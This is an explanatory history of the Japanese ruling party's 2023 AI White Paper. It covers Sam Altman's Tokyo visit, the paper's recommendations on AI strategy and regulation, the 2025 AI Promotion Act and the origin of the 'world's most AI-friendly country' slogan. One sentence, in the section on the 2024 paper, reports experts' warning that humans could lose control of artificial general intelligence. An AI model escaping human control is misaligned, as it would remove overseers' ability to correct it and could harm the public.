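# Japan's LDP AI White Paper of 2023 and the phrase "world's most AI-friendly country"

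## What was the LDP's AI White Paper, and what did Sam Altman's visit have to do with it?

*The AI White Paper: Japan's National Strategy in the New Era of AI* is a set of policy proposals that lawmakers of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) issued in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The lawmakers, members of the party's Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, asked the government for a new national AI strategy and made recommendations on computing power, data, the use of AI in public offices, and regulation. People often associate the paper with the slogan "the world's most AI-friendly country", which the party adopted only a year later. They also associate it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who visited Tokyo within weeks of the paper's release.

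The LDP's draft *AI White Paper* (2023), dated 30 March, was already a complete text with thirty recommendations when Altman met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and, separately, the project team on 10 April. His visit therefore did not produce the paper. The team took the draft mark off its summary on 13 April. There is no confirmation that anyone presented the paper to Altman.

### A party paper and a government paper

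The White Paper was a party document, though it is easy to mistake for a government one because Kishida was both prime minister and president of the LDP. The difference is clearer in the Japanese title than in the English, because Japanese ministries call their white papers *hakusho*, while the project team used the English loan *howaito pēpā*.

An LDP proposal starts with a project team, which hears from experts and writes a text. The AI White Paper's team worked within the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society, headed by Takuya Hirai. The title page of the LDP's *Digital Nippon 2023* (2023), a broader set of proposals from the same headquarters, lists the headquarters under the Policy Research Council, whose approval makes a proposal LDP policy. The party then presents the text to the prime minister or a minister. The government decides what, if anything, to do with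 it, since a party paper doesn't bind ministries or commit public money.

Some later cases suggest how that last step works. On 21 May 2026 the digital minister, Matsumoto, listened to an overview of the headquarters' newest proposals and exchanged views on them, according to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026" from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026). A minister who receives a proposal this way is not obliged to carry it out, but officials do respond to such texts. The Cabinet Office's undated *Measures in Light of the Proposals of the LDP's AI and Web3 Subcommittee* treats the party's request as one input among others, setting it beside an instruction from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. The party wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to grow from 30 staff to 60 as a first step, while Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, the British level.

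Party drafters may also write with a particular government document in mind from the start. In April 2026, Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, citing the news agency Kyodo, described a proposal for 1 trillion yen of investment and more than 3,000 new AI experts. The party meant the proposal to feed into the summer revision of the government's AI Basic Plan, but the LDP's digital headquarters had not yet discussed the details.

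Much of the argument in these documents depends on the distinction between soft law and hard law. Soft law means guidelines and standards that companies follow voluntarily, with no legal penalty for ignoring them. Hard law means binding statutes and regulations. The LDP's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) uses the terms in this sense, and its main example of soft law is a set of government guidelines for AI businesses. The March 2023 draft describes Japan's practice since 2019 as soft law for AI in general, with hard law only in the statutes for particular fields such as medicine and transport. The 2023 paper is a request to the government, which can make both kinds of law, and is not itself either kind.

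### The project team and its seven hearings

The party set up the project team on 3 February 2023, with Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, as chair. The team held its first hearing the same day and its seventh on 23 March, and it had a draft a week later.

The draft lists the hearings. On 3 February officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency and the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe described AI policy in Japan and abroad. Two weeks later Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, and Kazuto Ataka of Keio University, who was also a strategist at the internet group Z Holdings, spoke about national strategy. Matsuo told the team that AI would probably affect nearly all existing white-collar work, and the team put the remark near the top of its text. On 22 February speakers from the Digital Agency and an association for AI contract-review technology discussed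 regulation.

In March the team turned to risks and resources. Joichi Ito of the Chiba Institute of Technology spoke on 3 March, as did Kojin Oshiba, co-founder of Robust Intelligence, who covered risk and governance. On 14 March Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories and Toru Nishikawa of the AI company Preferred Networks discussed data and computing power. Kitano compared what was happening to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. On 17 March Microsoft Japan explained ChatGPT and OpenAI, and a University of Tokyo professor spoke about "personal AI". Ren Ito, chief operating officer of Stability AI, gave the last talk, on trends abroad.

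The project team heard about OpenAI from Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, more than three weeks before it heard from Altman. Apart from officials, the speakers were mostly people who build, sell, study or advise on AI. The list includes no trade union, consumer group or association of artists and writers, although the team did write about jobs, privacy and copyright.

Outside professionals helped write the text. The draft lists five members of a working group: Takuya Kudo of the consultancy McKinsey, Sanbe, and the lawyers Atsushi Okada, Keiji Tonomura and Koyano. Koyano ran the group's secretariat. Kudo's name is missing from the English version. The project team thanked the group for substantial help in sorting out the issues and drafting the text. Sanbe (2023), in the law-firm notice *AI White Paper*, described the draft as including the working group's own recommendations. According to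 the 2024 paper, Okada, Tonomura and Koyano were among five specialists who brought the project team an outline for a binding AI law in February 2024.

Taira is the only politician named in the 2023 English text, but accounts of the LDP's AI policy often feature Akihisa Shiozaki as well. The best dated evidence for Shiozaki's role is a CNET Japan report from the summer of 2023, which nishio reproduced in machine translation in *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*. The report calls Shiozaki the project team's "executive director" and says Shiozaki presented the party's AI proposals to a Tokyo conference. MLex's *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*, an undated news story, describes Shiozaki as an architect of the party's AI policy. Shiozaki probably already held the executive director post in April 2023, but neither account establishes that, or which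 parts of the paper were Shiozaki's work.

### From draft to handover

The draft of 30 March is stamped "strictly confidential", but Sanbe's notice of the same date describes it as published and points readers to the full text and a summary online. Anyone at OpenAI who read Japanese could have studied it eleven days before Altman's meetings.

The firmest date for the final version comes from the LDP's *AI White Paper (Summary)* (2023), a set of slides whose file name includes the date 13 April, the word "final" and a note that someone had removed the draft mark. The date of the Policy Research Council's approval is less certain. nishio's *AI web3 White Paper* includes an undated copy of a post in which Taira announced that the council had just approved the AI paper and a companion paper on web3 (internet services built on blockchains), and that both were now LDP policy. The council may have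 given its approval on or about 13 April, which would explain why the draft mark was removed then, but that is a guess. One can say with some confidence only that the approval came between the draft and the handover to Kishida.

The handover took place on 9 May at the prime minister's official residence. The date comes from the party's news item of 11 May, which nishio also copied in translation.

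| Date in 2023 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | The LDP sets up the project team, which holds its first hearing | March draft |
| 23 March | The team holds its seventh hearing | March draft |
| 30 March | The team publishes its draft | Sanbe |
| 10 April | Altman speaks at a project team session | 2024 paper |
| 13 April | The team finishes the summary without the draft mark | Summary |
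| Date unknown | The Policy Research Council approves the paper | nishio |
| 9 May | The team hands the paper to Kishida | nishio |

On the morning of 11 May, Kishida attended the first meeting of a new AI Strategy Council. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the 1st AI Strategy Council* (2023) lists Matsuo as chair and eight members, including Kitano, another of the hearing speakers, and Okada from the working group. Officials must have been preparing the council before the paper's formal handover, because two days is too short a time to assemble one. The Cabinet Office also briefed the project team about the council that day. The project team later counted the council among the 2023 proposals that the government had carried out, and wrote in the 2024 paper that most of them had been realised. This is the party's assessment of its own work. Still, the overlap in people and the regular briefings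 make it believable that the paper influenced the government, though they don't show which decisions the government would have taken anyway.

### Altman's meetings on 10 April

Altman chose Japan for his first overseas trip since the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Observer article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Visits Japan As Its Government Embraces ChatGPT* (2023). Italy had just temporarily banned the chatbot over privacy concerns, and Japan was about to host that year's meetings of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies.

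Before Altman met Kishida, Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno, the government's spokesman, told reporters that Japan would consider using technology such as ChatGPT in government if it could resolve concerns about privacy and cybersecurity. The Inquirer's *Japan eyes government AI adoption as OpenAI CEO mulls opening office* (2023), an early version of a Reuters story, shows that the remark came before the meeting, so it cannot have been a concession Altman won there. Matsuno was thinking of office work, where AI might reduce civil servants' workload once the government had worked out how to deal with risks such as data leaks. Three days earlier, Taro Kono, the minister for digital transformation, had been less enthusiastic. He hoped that AI would help to reform working practices in government but thought it would be difficult to bring ChatGPT into public offices soon because it produced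 falsehoods.

Matsuno and Altman gave consistent accounts of the meeting with Kishida. According to *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (Arab News, 2023), a later version of the Reuters story, Matsuno said the two men exchanged views on AI's technical progress, its merits and its risks, including those to privacy and copyright. Altman told reporters that they had discussed the technology's potential and "how to mitigate the downsides" (Taipei Times, 2023). He also said that OpenAI was looking at opening an office in Japan and would improve its models for the Japanese language and culture. LatestLY, relaying a Kyodo report, added that he had explained ChatGPT's advantages and disadvantages to Kishida, who would chair the G7 summit in Hiroshima the following month. None of these reports mentions the white paper.

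Less is known about the meeting at LDP headquarters. According to Arab News, Altman said he hoped Japan would play a part in both adopting AI and making rules for it. The project team's record, an annex to the 2024 paper, has one line on the meeting, which gives the date, lists Altman as the only speaker, and describes the topic as the use of ChatGPT and other AI. It contains nothing about the team presenting its paper.

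Altman also reportedly gave the party a list of proposals. Neither the Reuters story nor the annex contains one, so I could not confirm its contents or whether any documents were exchanged. This is not very surprising given how the party's policy divisions work. The LDP's *Proposals on the Organisation and Management of the Digital Society Promotion Headquarters*, an undated critique by a group of the party's "reverse mentors", complains that the divisions keep speakers' names and remarks private to encourage open discussion, and publish almost none of their materials. A presentation could therefore have happened without a public record. The lawmakers already had a finished draft, which discussed Altman's product on its first page.

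The White Paper changed very little between the draft of 30 March and the summary of 13 April, so there is little sign that Altman influenced it. Both documents contain the same thirty recommendations under the same five headings, and most of the differences are minor points of grammar. In a slightly more interesting edit, a proposal to supply AI developers with Japanese-language data to correct a "language bias" now refers to "Japan-related data" and "data bias". This fits Altman's talk of language and culture, but it also brings the wording into line with points made in the draft before he arrived. The draft already called for a larger share of Japan-related material in the training data of both foreign and domestic models, and it included a complaint that foreign image generators drew Japan badly.

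## What did the 2023 paper recommend, and did it call for light regulation?

Most of the 2023 paper's thirty recommendations are about promoting AI, and only seven are in its chapter on regulation. In that chapter, the project team asked the government to study binding law for the most serious risks, which went beyond anything Japan had at the time. It also wanted to loosen older rules that hindered new AI businesses. "Light-touch" fairly describes the loosening but not the request to study binding law.

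The fullest statement of the team's reasoning is the LDP's March draft, whose recommendations all survive in the final summary.

### Why the team wanted a new strategy

The first chapter mostly describes Japan's weaknesses in digital technology and AI. In September 2022 the Swiss business school IMD had ranked Japan 29th of 63 countries for digital competitiveness, and last on some measures, including the use of data. About 21 percent of Japanese companies used AI, against 44 percent of American ones. At CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, authors in China accounted for 45 percent of the previous year's submissions and authors in Japan for 1.5 percent. But in the next chapter, the team names image recognition as a field in which Japanese companies have competitive technology. Companies can sell good products without submitting many papers, so the conference figure is weak evidence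 that Japan had fallen behind.

The United States planned to put 2.6 billion dollars into computing and data for AI, and Britain had announced 900 million pounds for supercomputing, with the aim of building a British language model. Japan, meanwhile, was about to let its AI strategy lapse. The government had adopted the strategy in 2019 and kept revising it until 2022, but it planned no 2023 edition and meant to report its AI work in one chapter of a general innovation strategy.

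The team asked for a new national strategy, ambitious enough to give Japan an advantage over other countries. It also asked for a "command tower", meaning a body with enough staff to direct AI policy across the ministries. It did not say which body this should be, and none of its thirty recommendations includes a budget figure.

### Foreign models, Japanese data and shared computers

Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Many of the experts the team consulted agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive one in the short term using only domestic resources. The team therefore recommended making heavy use of foreign platforms, so that Japanese engineers would learn by building products on them. It also recommended that the state keep funding basic research in Japan, and it wanted an "AI hub" where companies could meet researchers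 able to solve their problems.

Data was more promising in principle. Japan's universal health insurance has produced high-quality medical records, for example, but different systems store them in different formats, which makes them hard to combine. The team asked the government to archive public data in a form model developers could use, and to lead work on a large collection of Japanese text. It also planned to supply Japanese data to foreign developers, even though this could help competitors, because it expected Japan's economy to suffer if the world's main AI models handled Japanese subjects badly.

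The team cited research showing that foundation models improve dramatically once training uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Few organisations anywhere could supply that much computing power. A training run could take months, and developers would need several to get a good model. The team recommended a national pool of computing power for companies and public bodies to share, citing as an example the AI Bridging Cloud, a computing service at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. It also asked for more support for the design of advanced semiconductors.

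### Ministries and companies as users

The most concrete proposals are in the chapter on government. The team wanted several pilot projects to start at once and show results quickly. Its examples were drafting ministers' parliamentary answers, helping to draft legislation, analysing official statistics and writing minutes. AI could also check application forms for mistakes and answer the public's questions about rules. A support team inside the government would collect examples and help other offices copy them.

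The team wanted the state to become a "launch customer" for AI, partly because of Japan's shrinking workforce and tight public finances. It also thought this would make local governments and companies more willing to take risks of their own. It wanted to adjust the special zones in which the government relaxes national rules for a particular city. The "Super City" scheme required a city to offer advanced services in roughly five fields or more, and the team thought a city using AI well in one or two fields should also get support.

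The chapter on companies is less substantial. The team recommended an urgent study of how foundation models would affect Japanese industries, help for small firms moving to cloud computing, retraining for workers, and a chief digital officer at every company above a certain size. In most of these proposals, the team asked the government to "encourage" or "support" something without naming a subsidy, tax break or law that would do it. The team also used some old evidence, citing a consultancy's 2018 survey to support its claim that Japanese firms lagged behind.

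### The case for binding law

The Japanese government had relied on soft law to avoid obstructing innovation, but the project team thought this approach was becoming harder to defend. China already had binding rules in force, the European Union was preparing a law that would sort AI risks into four levels, and American legislators had been working on bipartisan bills. The EU and the United States were also trying to make their rules compatible.

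The team's argument was largely commercial. AI products increasingly crossed borders, and the leading foundation models were mainly Western. If Japan's rules drifted too far from those of other countries, its AI market could become isolated. Security risks such as military use were also growing. The team concluded that the risks of choosing a framework entirely unlike the Western one would come to outweigh the benefits.

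In the English version, this would happen "in the near future", while in the Japanese it would happen *izure*, "eventually". Similarly, the assumptions behind Japan's policy "face a major challenge" in English but are "changing greatly" in Japanese. Foreign readers therefore got a more urgent case for change than Japanese readers did.

The team named three areas of serious risk, which it drew from debates abroad:

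- **Human rights, health and safety.** The examples include crime, invasion of privacy, state surveillance of citizens, and AI that exploits children or disabled people.
- **National security.** Here the team listed military use, cyberattacks, disinformation, leaks of data and technology to other countries, and imported AI products with spying functions.
- **Democratic processes.** The team worried about foreign interference in elections, deepfakes of politicians, and people using AI to flood a consultation on a bill with comments.

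The AI White Paper then recommended that the government analyse the rules under discussion in the EU, the United States, China and elsewhere, and study in concrete terms the areas that seemed to need measures "including legal regulation". It also recommended that Japan use its 2023 G7 presidency to take an active part in writing international rules.

The team asked for a study and offered no draft law, regulator, penalty or deadline. Still, Japan had no hard law aimed at AI in general, as the party's English slides, *The AI White Paper* (2023), also note. A ruling-party group that wanted to keep Japan without one would have had little reason to ask for the study.

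### The case for loosening other rules

The rest of the chapter is friendlier to business. The team wanted to remove "analog regulations", its term for rules that require paper documents, inspection by eye or someone's physical presence. The Digital Agency was already reviewing Japanese law for such rules. The team expected AI that could inspect things from images to make more of these rules unnecessary, and their removal, in turn, to create a market for better AI.

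The white paper also recommended faster and simpler ways around existing rules. One was the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules. Another was the "grey zone" procedure, which lets a company find out in advance whether a regulation would cover a planned business. The team complained that new AI businesses often ran into vested interests and political friction, and feared that Japan would fall behind while new services appeared abroad.

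The team doubted that statutes alone could keep pace with AI, so where the government did legislate, the team wanted officials to combine statutes with guidelines and standards that they could update quickly. It treated copyright separately from regulation and asked the government to consider guidelines on generative AI that would help the technology advance, prevent abuse and let Japan's content industry grow. It proposed no change to copyright law. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023) explains that the law already allowed developers, in principle, to train AI on copyrighted works without permission.

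In its last recommendations, the team wanted AI literacy in the public school curriculum and quick guidance on whether pupils could use large language models. The English slides have "regulations are necessary" for using AI in "addressing challenges in schools", but this is an unreliable translation of Japanese text about rules for using AI in school assignments.

### Does "light-touch" describe the paper?

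A light-touch approach usually means relying on soft law and existing statutes and adding few binding duties for AI. This describes Japan's policy in early 2023. It also describes most of the tools the team had in mind, since four of the thirty recommendations propose or tentatively suggest new guidelines and only one raises the possibility of new law for AI.

Calling the recommendations "light regulation" hides the team's wish to move away from the existing policy, at least for the three areas of serious risk. They are better described as selective, with possible hard law for a few grave dangers, guidelines for most other things, and fewer old rules in the way. The text doesn't show how heavy the resulting regulation would have been, because the team left that to the study. The team's commercial argument could also count against binding rules. If the main reason for them is to stay close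 to Europe and America, the case for them weakens whenever those governments relax their own.

### What the government did next

The LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) lists the AI Strategy Council, large-scale computing power, the Hiroshima AI Process and guidelines for AI businesses as progress "from proposals to implementation", and says the ideas in the party's white papers "have been reliably translated into real policy". All of these things happened, but it is much harder to show that the 2023 paper caused them, because the government had other reasons to act and in some cases had already begun.

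The new AI council is the party's best evidence that its paper influenced the government. The team had asked for a command tower, and a few weeks later Sim (2023), in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*, called the council "effectively a control tower for AI policy". However, the government created it by reorganising an older AI council, according to JST. Officials had also begun coordinating before the party formally delivered its paper on 9 May. Minutes of the government's AI Strategy Team show that officials from across the ministries met on 24 April, under Kishida's adviser Hideki Murai, to discuss precautions for using ChatGPT, possible uses in ministries and preparations for the G7. Kishida announced the council on the day the paper was delivered, as Jiji Press reported that evening. The team had written its draft by 30 March, so its ideas may have reached officials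 before then, but these records don't show that they did.

At the council's first meeting, on 11 May, one member argued, much as the project team had, that reasonable regulation of serious risks to human rights, national security and democracy could help businesses by making the rules more predictable. These are the paper's three areas. The Cabinet Office's minutes do not name the speaker, but Okada, a lawyer who had helped with the paper, sat on the council, so the resemblance may not be a coincidence. Another member wanted soft law as far as possible. A third warned that safety rules could hold back the technology if Japan wrote them before it had built its own large language model. Kishida took neither side and spoke of balancing promotion and regulation.

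The council's first document, the *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* of 26 May, was milder than the party's paper. The council called for "guardrails" but expected developers, providers and users to assess risks themselves first. The council said the government should deal with known risks under existing laws and guidelines, and consider a new response only where these might fall short. It listed seven concerns, including crime, disinformation, copyright and unemployment, and left security questions to specialised divisions. It did not repeat the request to study legislation in the three areas. It agreed with the party more closely on development, and considered computing power and data the most important things for the government to provide.

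Several smaller steps also match the paper. The Cabinet Office (2024) lists an agreement among ministries on using generative AI at work and provisional guidelines for schools, but the education ministry was already consulting experts about the school guidelines by 11 May. On computing power, the industry minister told the council that he would first expand the AI Bridging Cloud and support private firms with money from the previous fiscal year's supplementary budget. That fiscal year ended on 31 March, one day after the date on the party's draft, so the paper can't have led to this funding, although it may have affected how officials spent it. The business guidelines of April 2024 also had predecessors, since a timeline by the Washington think tank CSIS (2025) includes government guidelines on AI from 2019 and 2022.

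The Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on shared principles for advanced AI, has an even longer history. Japan proposed draft principles for AI research when it chaired the G7 in 2016, and a University of Tokyo policy paper of March 2023 urged it to lead again. In late April, G7 digital ministers agreed to set up a forum on generative AI. G7 leaders agreed to start the Hiroshima process in May, as Reuters' *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week* (2023) reported. The project team's call to use the G7 presidency was therefore one of several, and hosting the summit would have given Japan a reason to act anyway. The G7 agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct in October and a broader framework in December. In May 2024 Kishida launched a "Friends Group" to extend the work to other countries, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan.

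The 2023 paper did not propose an AI safety institute, and the one Japan created fairly clearly originated elsewhere. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Britain and the United States set up their own institutes. The Cabinet Office traces Japan's institute to these events and to an instruction from Kishida at the council's seventh meeting, in December. The institute opened on 14 February 2024 to study how to evaluate AI safety. The industry ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024) gives growing international interest in AI safety as the reason for the launch.

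The government was slower to take up the request for a study of binding law. The party's specialists had an outline of a law for the most advanced models ready in February 2024. In May, officials circulated a paper on AI rules that discussed when binding law might be appropriate and considered high-risk developers separately from other businesses. A government study group on the question first met on 2 August 2024, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, sixteen months after the project team's draft. The AI Promotion Act followed in 2025.

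## Where did the phrase "world's most AI-friendly country" come from?

The slogan is the subtitle of the project team's 2024 paper, dated 11 April. It does not appear in the English text of the 2023 paper. The LDP's Japanese draft of March 2023 and its Japanese summary of 13 April 2023 also don't contain *furendorii*, the Japanese borrowing of "friendly". The final full-length Japanese version could still contain the slogan, but the summary would probably have included it too.

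The closest expressions in the 2023 draft are "AI-ready society", which was the aim of the government's 2019 AI strategy, and "AI-native era", the team's name for a time when people would routinely use AI every day. The team already wanted Japan to get ahead of other countries in AI, but it did not yet use the phrase "world's most AI-friendly country" for that goal.

It is harder to establish who used the phrase first. Taira, Shiozaki or Kishida may have said it in a speech or an interview before April 2024. Someone could also have suggested it to the project team, which held 33 sessions from 10 April 2023 to 21 March 2024 and consulted more than 80 experts. It is safe to say that the slogan entered the party's AI white papers after 2023, and that the 2024 paper made it a party goal.

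### What did "AI-friendly" mean?

The full Japanese subtitle is *sekai-ichi AI furendorii na kuni e*. The final *e* means "towards", so the party was setting a goal. People who remember it as a claim that Japan already was the most AI-friendly country have both the meaning and the year wrong. In the LDP's 2024 paper, the team worried that many Japanese organisations would be late to adopt AI, as they had been with cloud computing.

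The team defined the slogan as meaning the country with the most understanding of AI, where it is easiest to research, develop and implement AI. An earlier passage gives a shorter definition that mentions only implementation. "Understanding" is a slightly misleading translation, because the Japanese, *rikai ga aru*, can mean being sympathetic to something, as in "an understanding boss", as well as knowing about it. The party probably wanted a country that was receptive to AI, not just one with many experts.

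The team added that Japan should minimise the risks to its citizens while maximising the benefits. It saw competitiveness and safety as complementary, because a safe environment would encourage people to use AI and companies to develop it.

The chapter on competitiveness gives a better idea of what being AI-friendly would involve in practice. The team wanted the government to explain how privacy, copyright and industry laws applied to AI, so that companies would not avoid projects out of needless caution. It also wanted the government to answer companies' questions quickly, introduce a tax break linked to AI software, and extend to AI the subsidies that help small firms buy IT. It tied the slogan most directly to data centres, where it wanted government financial support to attract private investment. It cited a forecast that Japanese demand for servers and storage would grow by 15.8 percent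 a year until 2030, against 12.9 percent worldwide.

Much of this continues the 2023 paper, but the team had become more hopeful about Japanese models because several large companies, start-ups and research institutes had announced their own language models over the previous year. The team now wanted Japan to work on catching up in large general-purpose models while private developers tried smaller models and combinations of them. It also suggested that Japan collect data on the languages and cultures of developing countries, train AI on it, and give those countries the results.

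### The request for binding law

The 2024 paper is firmer about binding law than the 2023 paper. The team had first asked the government to study possible legislation for three areas of serious risk, but now asked it to establish a "minimum necessary" legal framework for AI models with extremely large risks.

The team still wanted to base Japan's approach on guidelines, because it thought that rigid rules would lag behind the technology. Companies would assess and reduce their own risks under the government's guidelines for AI businesses. But the team also thought that in some situations AI must not remain a black box. In listing the dangers of AI, it cited a warning from experts around the world that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence, with devastating results.

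The LDP's 2024 paper isn't entirely consistent about whether Japan needs hard law. In its opening chapter, it treats minimal hard law as something Japan needs to consider, but in the chapter on safety it calls minimal legal duties on safety and transparency "also necessary" for the development of AI that could endanger the public. The recommendation follows the stronger version, but the team left the government to decide which models the law would cover and what their developers would have to do. The team also asked for a review of existing statutes in medicine, finance and self-driving vehicles, where an AI malfunction could do great damage.

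The team had in mind a draft "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI", which five specialists presented to it on 16 February 2024. They were the lawyers Tonomura, Okada, Maruta and Koyano, and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) describes the draft as a private proposal aimed at "frontier AI models", meaning particularly powerful generative AI.

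The LDP working group's slides start from the Hiroshima AI Process, whose guidelines apply mainly to companies that develop or provide advanced AI. Each country, however, decides how to make companies follow them. Japan already had statutes regulating conduct in particular industries. The specialists asked whether frontier models needed their own law too, and pointed out that the EU, the United States and China were moving towards legal rules.

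The EU was their clearest example. Its institutions had agreed in outline in December 2023 on an AI law with extra duties for general-purpose AI that posed systemic risks. Fines could reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The American example was weaker because, as the specialists acknowledged, the president's executive order of October 2023 legally bound only federal agencies and did not directly create duties or penalties for private companies. They also cited a January 2024 measure under the order, concerning American cloud providers and the training of powerful models, but it was far from a general law on frontier AI.

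The party published this request for hard law under a subtitle about being friendly to AI, and its drafters saw no contradiction. They hoped Japan would attract talent and investment by finding the world's most rational balance between discipline and innovation. That balance may be harder to find than the paper suggests, but the slogan was not originally a promise to leave AI companies alone.

### The AI Promotion Act

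The government did not at first decide how to treat frontier developers. In the discussion paper that followed the 2024 paper, the Cabinet Office separately considered developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, companies that provided or used such AI, and AI that people were likely to abuse. Like the party, it argued that guardrails and innovation were compatible.

A government study group then met seven times and consulted 15 researchers, companies and others. Its interim report recommended stronger central direction, a national plan, and guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process. Companies would cooperate, while the government would investigate problems and offer guidance. For areas such as essential services, the group relied mainly on existing industry laws. It advised the government to take these steps and then keep studying whether future risks required more.

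The study group's final text reached the government on 4 February 2025, and the cabinet sent a bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 28 February, according to a newsletter by Fukuoka of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2025). The bill had only 28 articles. The Diet passed it on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June.

The Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the AI Promotion Act puts both of these last dates in Reiwa 6, or 2024. This must be a misprint, because the bill did not reach the Diet until 2025 and the Act's official number is No. 53 of 2025. Anyone who relied on the summary would wrongly place the Act within two months of the 2024 paper.

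The Act places most duties on the government. It sets up an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and requires a national plan for AI. The government must support research, shared facilities, training and education, and issue guidelines that follow international norms. The Act covers AI in general, including non-generative AI.

For companies, three parts of the Act matter most:

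- **Cooperation.** Businesses must cooperate with the measures that national and local authorities take under the Act.
- **Investigation.** The government can gather information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and consider what to do about them.
- **Guidance.** The government can give businesses guidance, advice and information.

The Act sets no penalty for a company that ignores the duty to cooperate. The government would have to rely on persuasion, on companies' wish to stay on good terms with officials, or on other laws. The criminal code and industry statutes still apply alongside the Act, so a company that breaks them with AI can still be penalized.

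The Act is a binding statute, but for companies it works much like soft law. It also differs from the draft of February 2024, in which specialists wanted to regulate developers of the most powerful models in particular. The Act gives all AI businesses the same general duty to cooperate. It provides for a later review, so the government could still add stricter rules.

The Liberal Democratic Party therefore gave itself rather too much credit in its 2026 paper when it described the Act as the result of the comprehensive legal framework it had proposed. The party called for legislation before the government acted, and its proposal may well have helped to put the subject on the agenda. But in 2024 it asked for legal duties for extremely risky models, which the Act doesn't single out.

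### How the slogan entered government documents

The summary of the Act ends with the aim of making Japan the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI. This is close to the party's 2024 definition, but the summary omits *furendorii* and the part about understanding AI, and has "use" in place of "implement".

The English slogan reappeared in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), whose provisional translation of 14 July 2026 twice gives Japan's aim as becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The government drew up the plan under the Act, so the original Japanese is probably the wording from the summary of the Act, or something very close to it. If so, the party built its slogan on an English loanword, officials replaced it with ordinary Japanese, and translators turned that back into "AI-friendly".

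| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2023 | 2023 paper, draft and summary | No "AI-friendly" slogan |
| 11 April 2024 | 2024 paper | *sekai-ichi AI furendorii na kuni*, "the world's most AI-friendly country" |
| 2025 | Summary of the AI Promotion Act | *mottomo AI o kaihatsu, katsuyō shiyasui kuni*, "the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI" |
| 19 May 2026 | 2026 paper | *sekai-ichi AI furendorii na shakai*, "the world's most AI-friendly society" |
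| July 2026 | Second AI Basic Plan, in English | "the most AI-friendly country in the world" |

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. In the July 2026 plan, the slogan first appears where the government describes work that began with the December plan, including an AI service for 180,000 government employees. The government later writes that Japan "will continue to aim" for the goal. It evidently regarded the slogan as part of its policy under both plans.

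As in 2024, the slogan expressed an aspiration. The government admitted in the July plan that Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment by 2025. It also wanted to prevent excessive dependence on any one country or company, whereas the 2023 paper had recommended heavy use of foreign platforms as a way to learn.

The Liberal Democratic Party had made a similar change two months earlier. In its 2026 paper, it rejected making every part of AI domestically, but wanted Japan to have more control over the AI used in defence, public administration, vital infrastructure and advanced research. Self-driving cars were one of its main worries. Systems that learn directly from driving data improve as they drive, so the party feared that foreign developers would collect the data, pull further ahead and leave Japanese carmakers dependent on them.

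By then the party also had a new goal, a "structural transformation toward an AI-driven nation", which meant redesigning industry, government and daily life on the assumption that AI was present everywhere. It thought extending its earlier strategy would no longer be enough, because AI agents could now plan and carry out tasks on their own. It proposed building trust through a combination of rules, technical controls such as model evaluation and audits, and better public knowledge of AI, and wanted to move beyond the argument over whether to have more or less regulation. The opening chapter uses the AI-friendly slogan to describe the party's past work, but the government was still using it as a current aim in July.

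### Why people date the slogan to 2023

The party itself has encouraged the mistake. In the 2026 paper, it wrote that it had issued its first AI white paper in spring 2023 and "since then" had pursued a national strategy under the banner of "the world's most AI-friendly society". A reader would naturally conclude that the banner dated from 2023. The sentence is the same in the Japanese edition, the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), so this is not a translation error.

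The sentence is wrong about when the party adopted the slogan, and it changes "country" to "society". It is defensible if it means only that the strategy began in 2023 and got its name later. The party had long treated the 2023 paper as the origin of everything that followed, and the LDP's 2024 paper called it the "Big Bang" of AI in Japan.

It cannot explain why anyone made the mistake before May 2026. A likely reason is that the events of April 2023 and April 2024 were similar, though this is an inference, and no source shows a writer confusing them. Altman spoke to the project team on 10 April 2023, when the party's first AI white paper was nearly finished. The 2024 paper is dated 11 April 2024, and OpenAI opened its Tokyo office within days of that date. Someone who remembered an LDP white paper on AI and OpenAI news from Tokyo in April could easily have put the slogan in the wrong year.

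The 2024 AI White Paper mentions Altman in the paragraph just before the one that introduces the slogan as Japan's goal, and the list of hearings at the back begins with his session in April 2023. A reader searching the party's white papers for Altman's name would therefore find it next to the slogan.

Some sources confused the two papers, but an October 2024 article in The Diplomat correctly linked the slogan to the second white paper. The article wrongly attributed that paper to the government instead of the LDP. The Boston Global Forum reposted the article under the title *Can Japan Become the 'World's Most AI-friendly Country'?*

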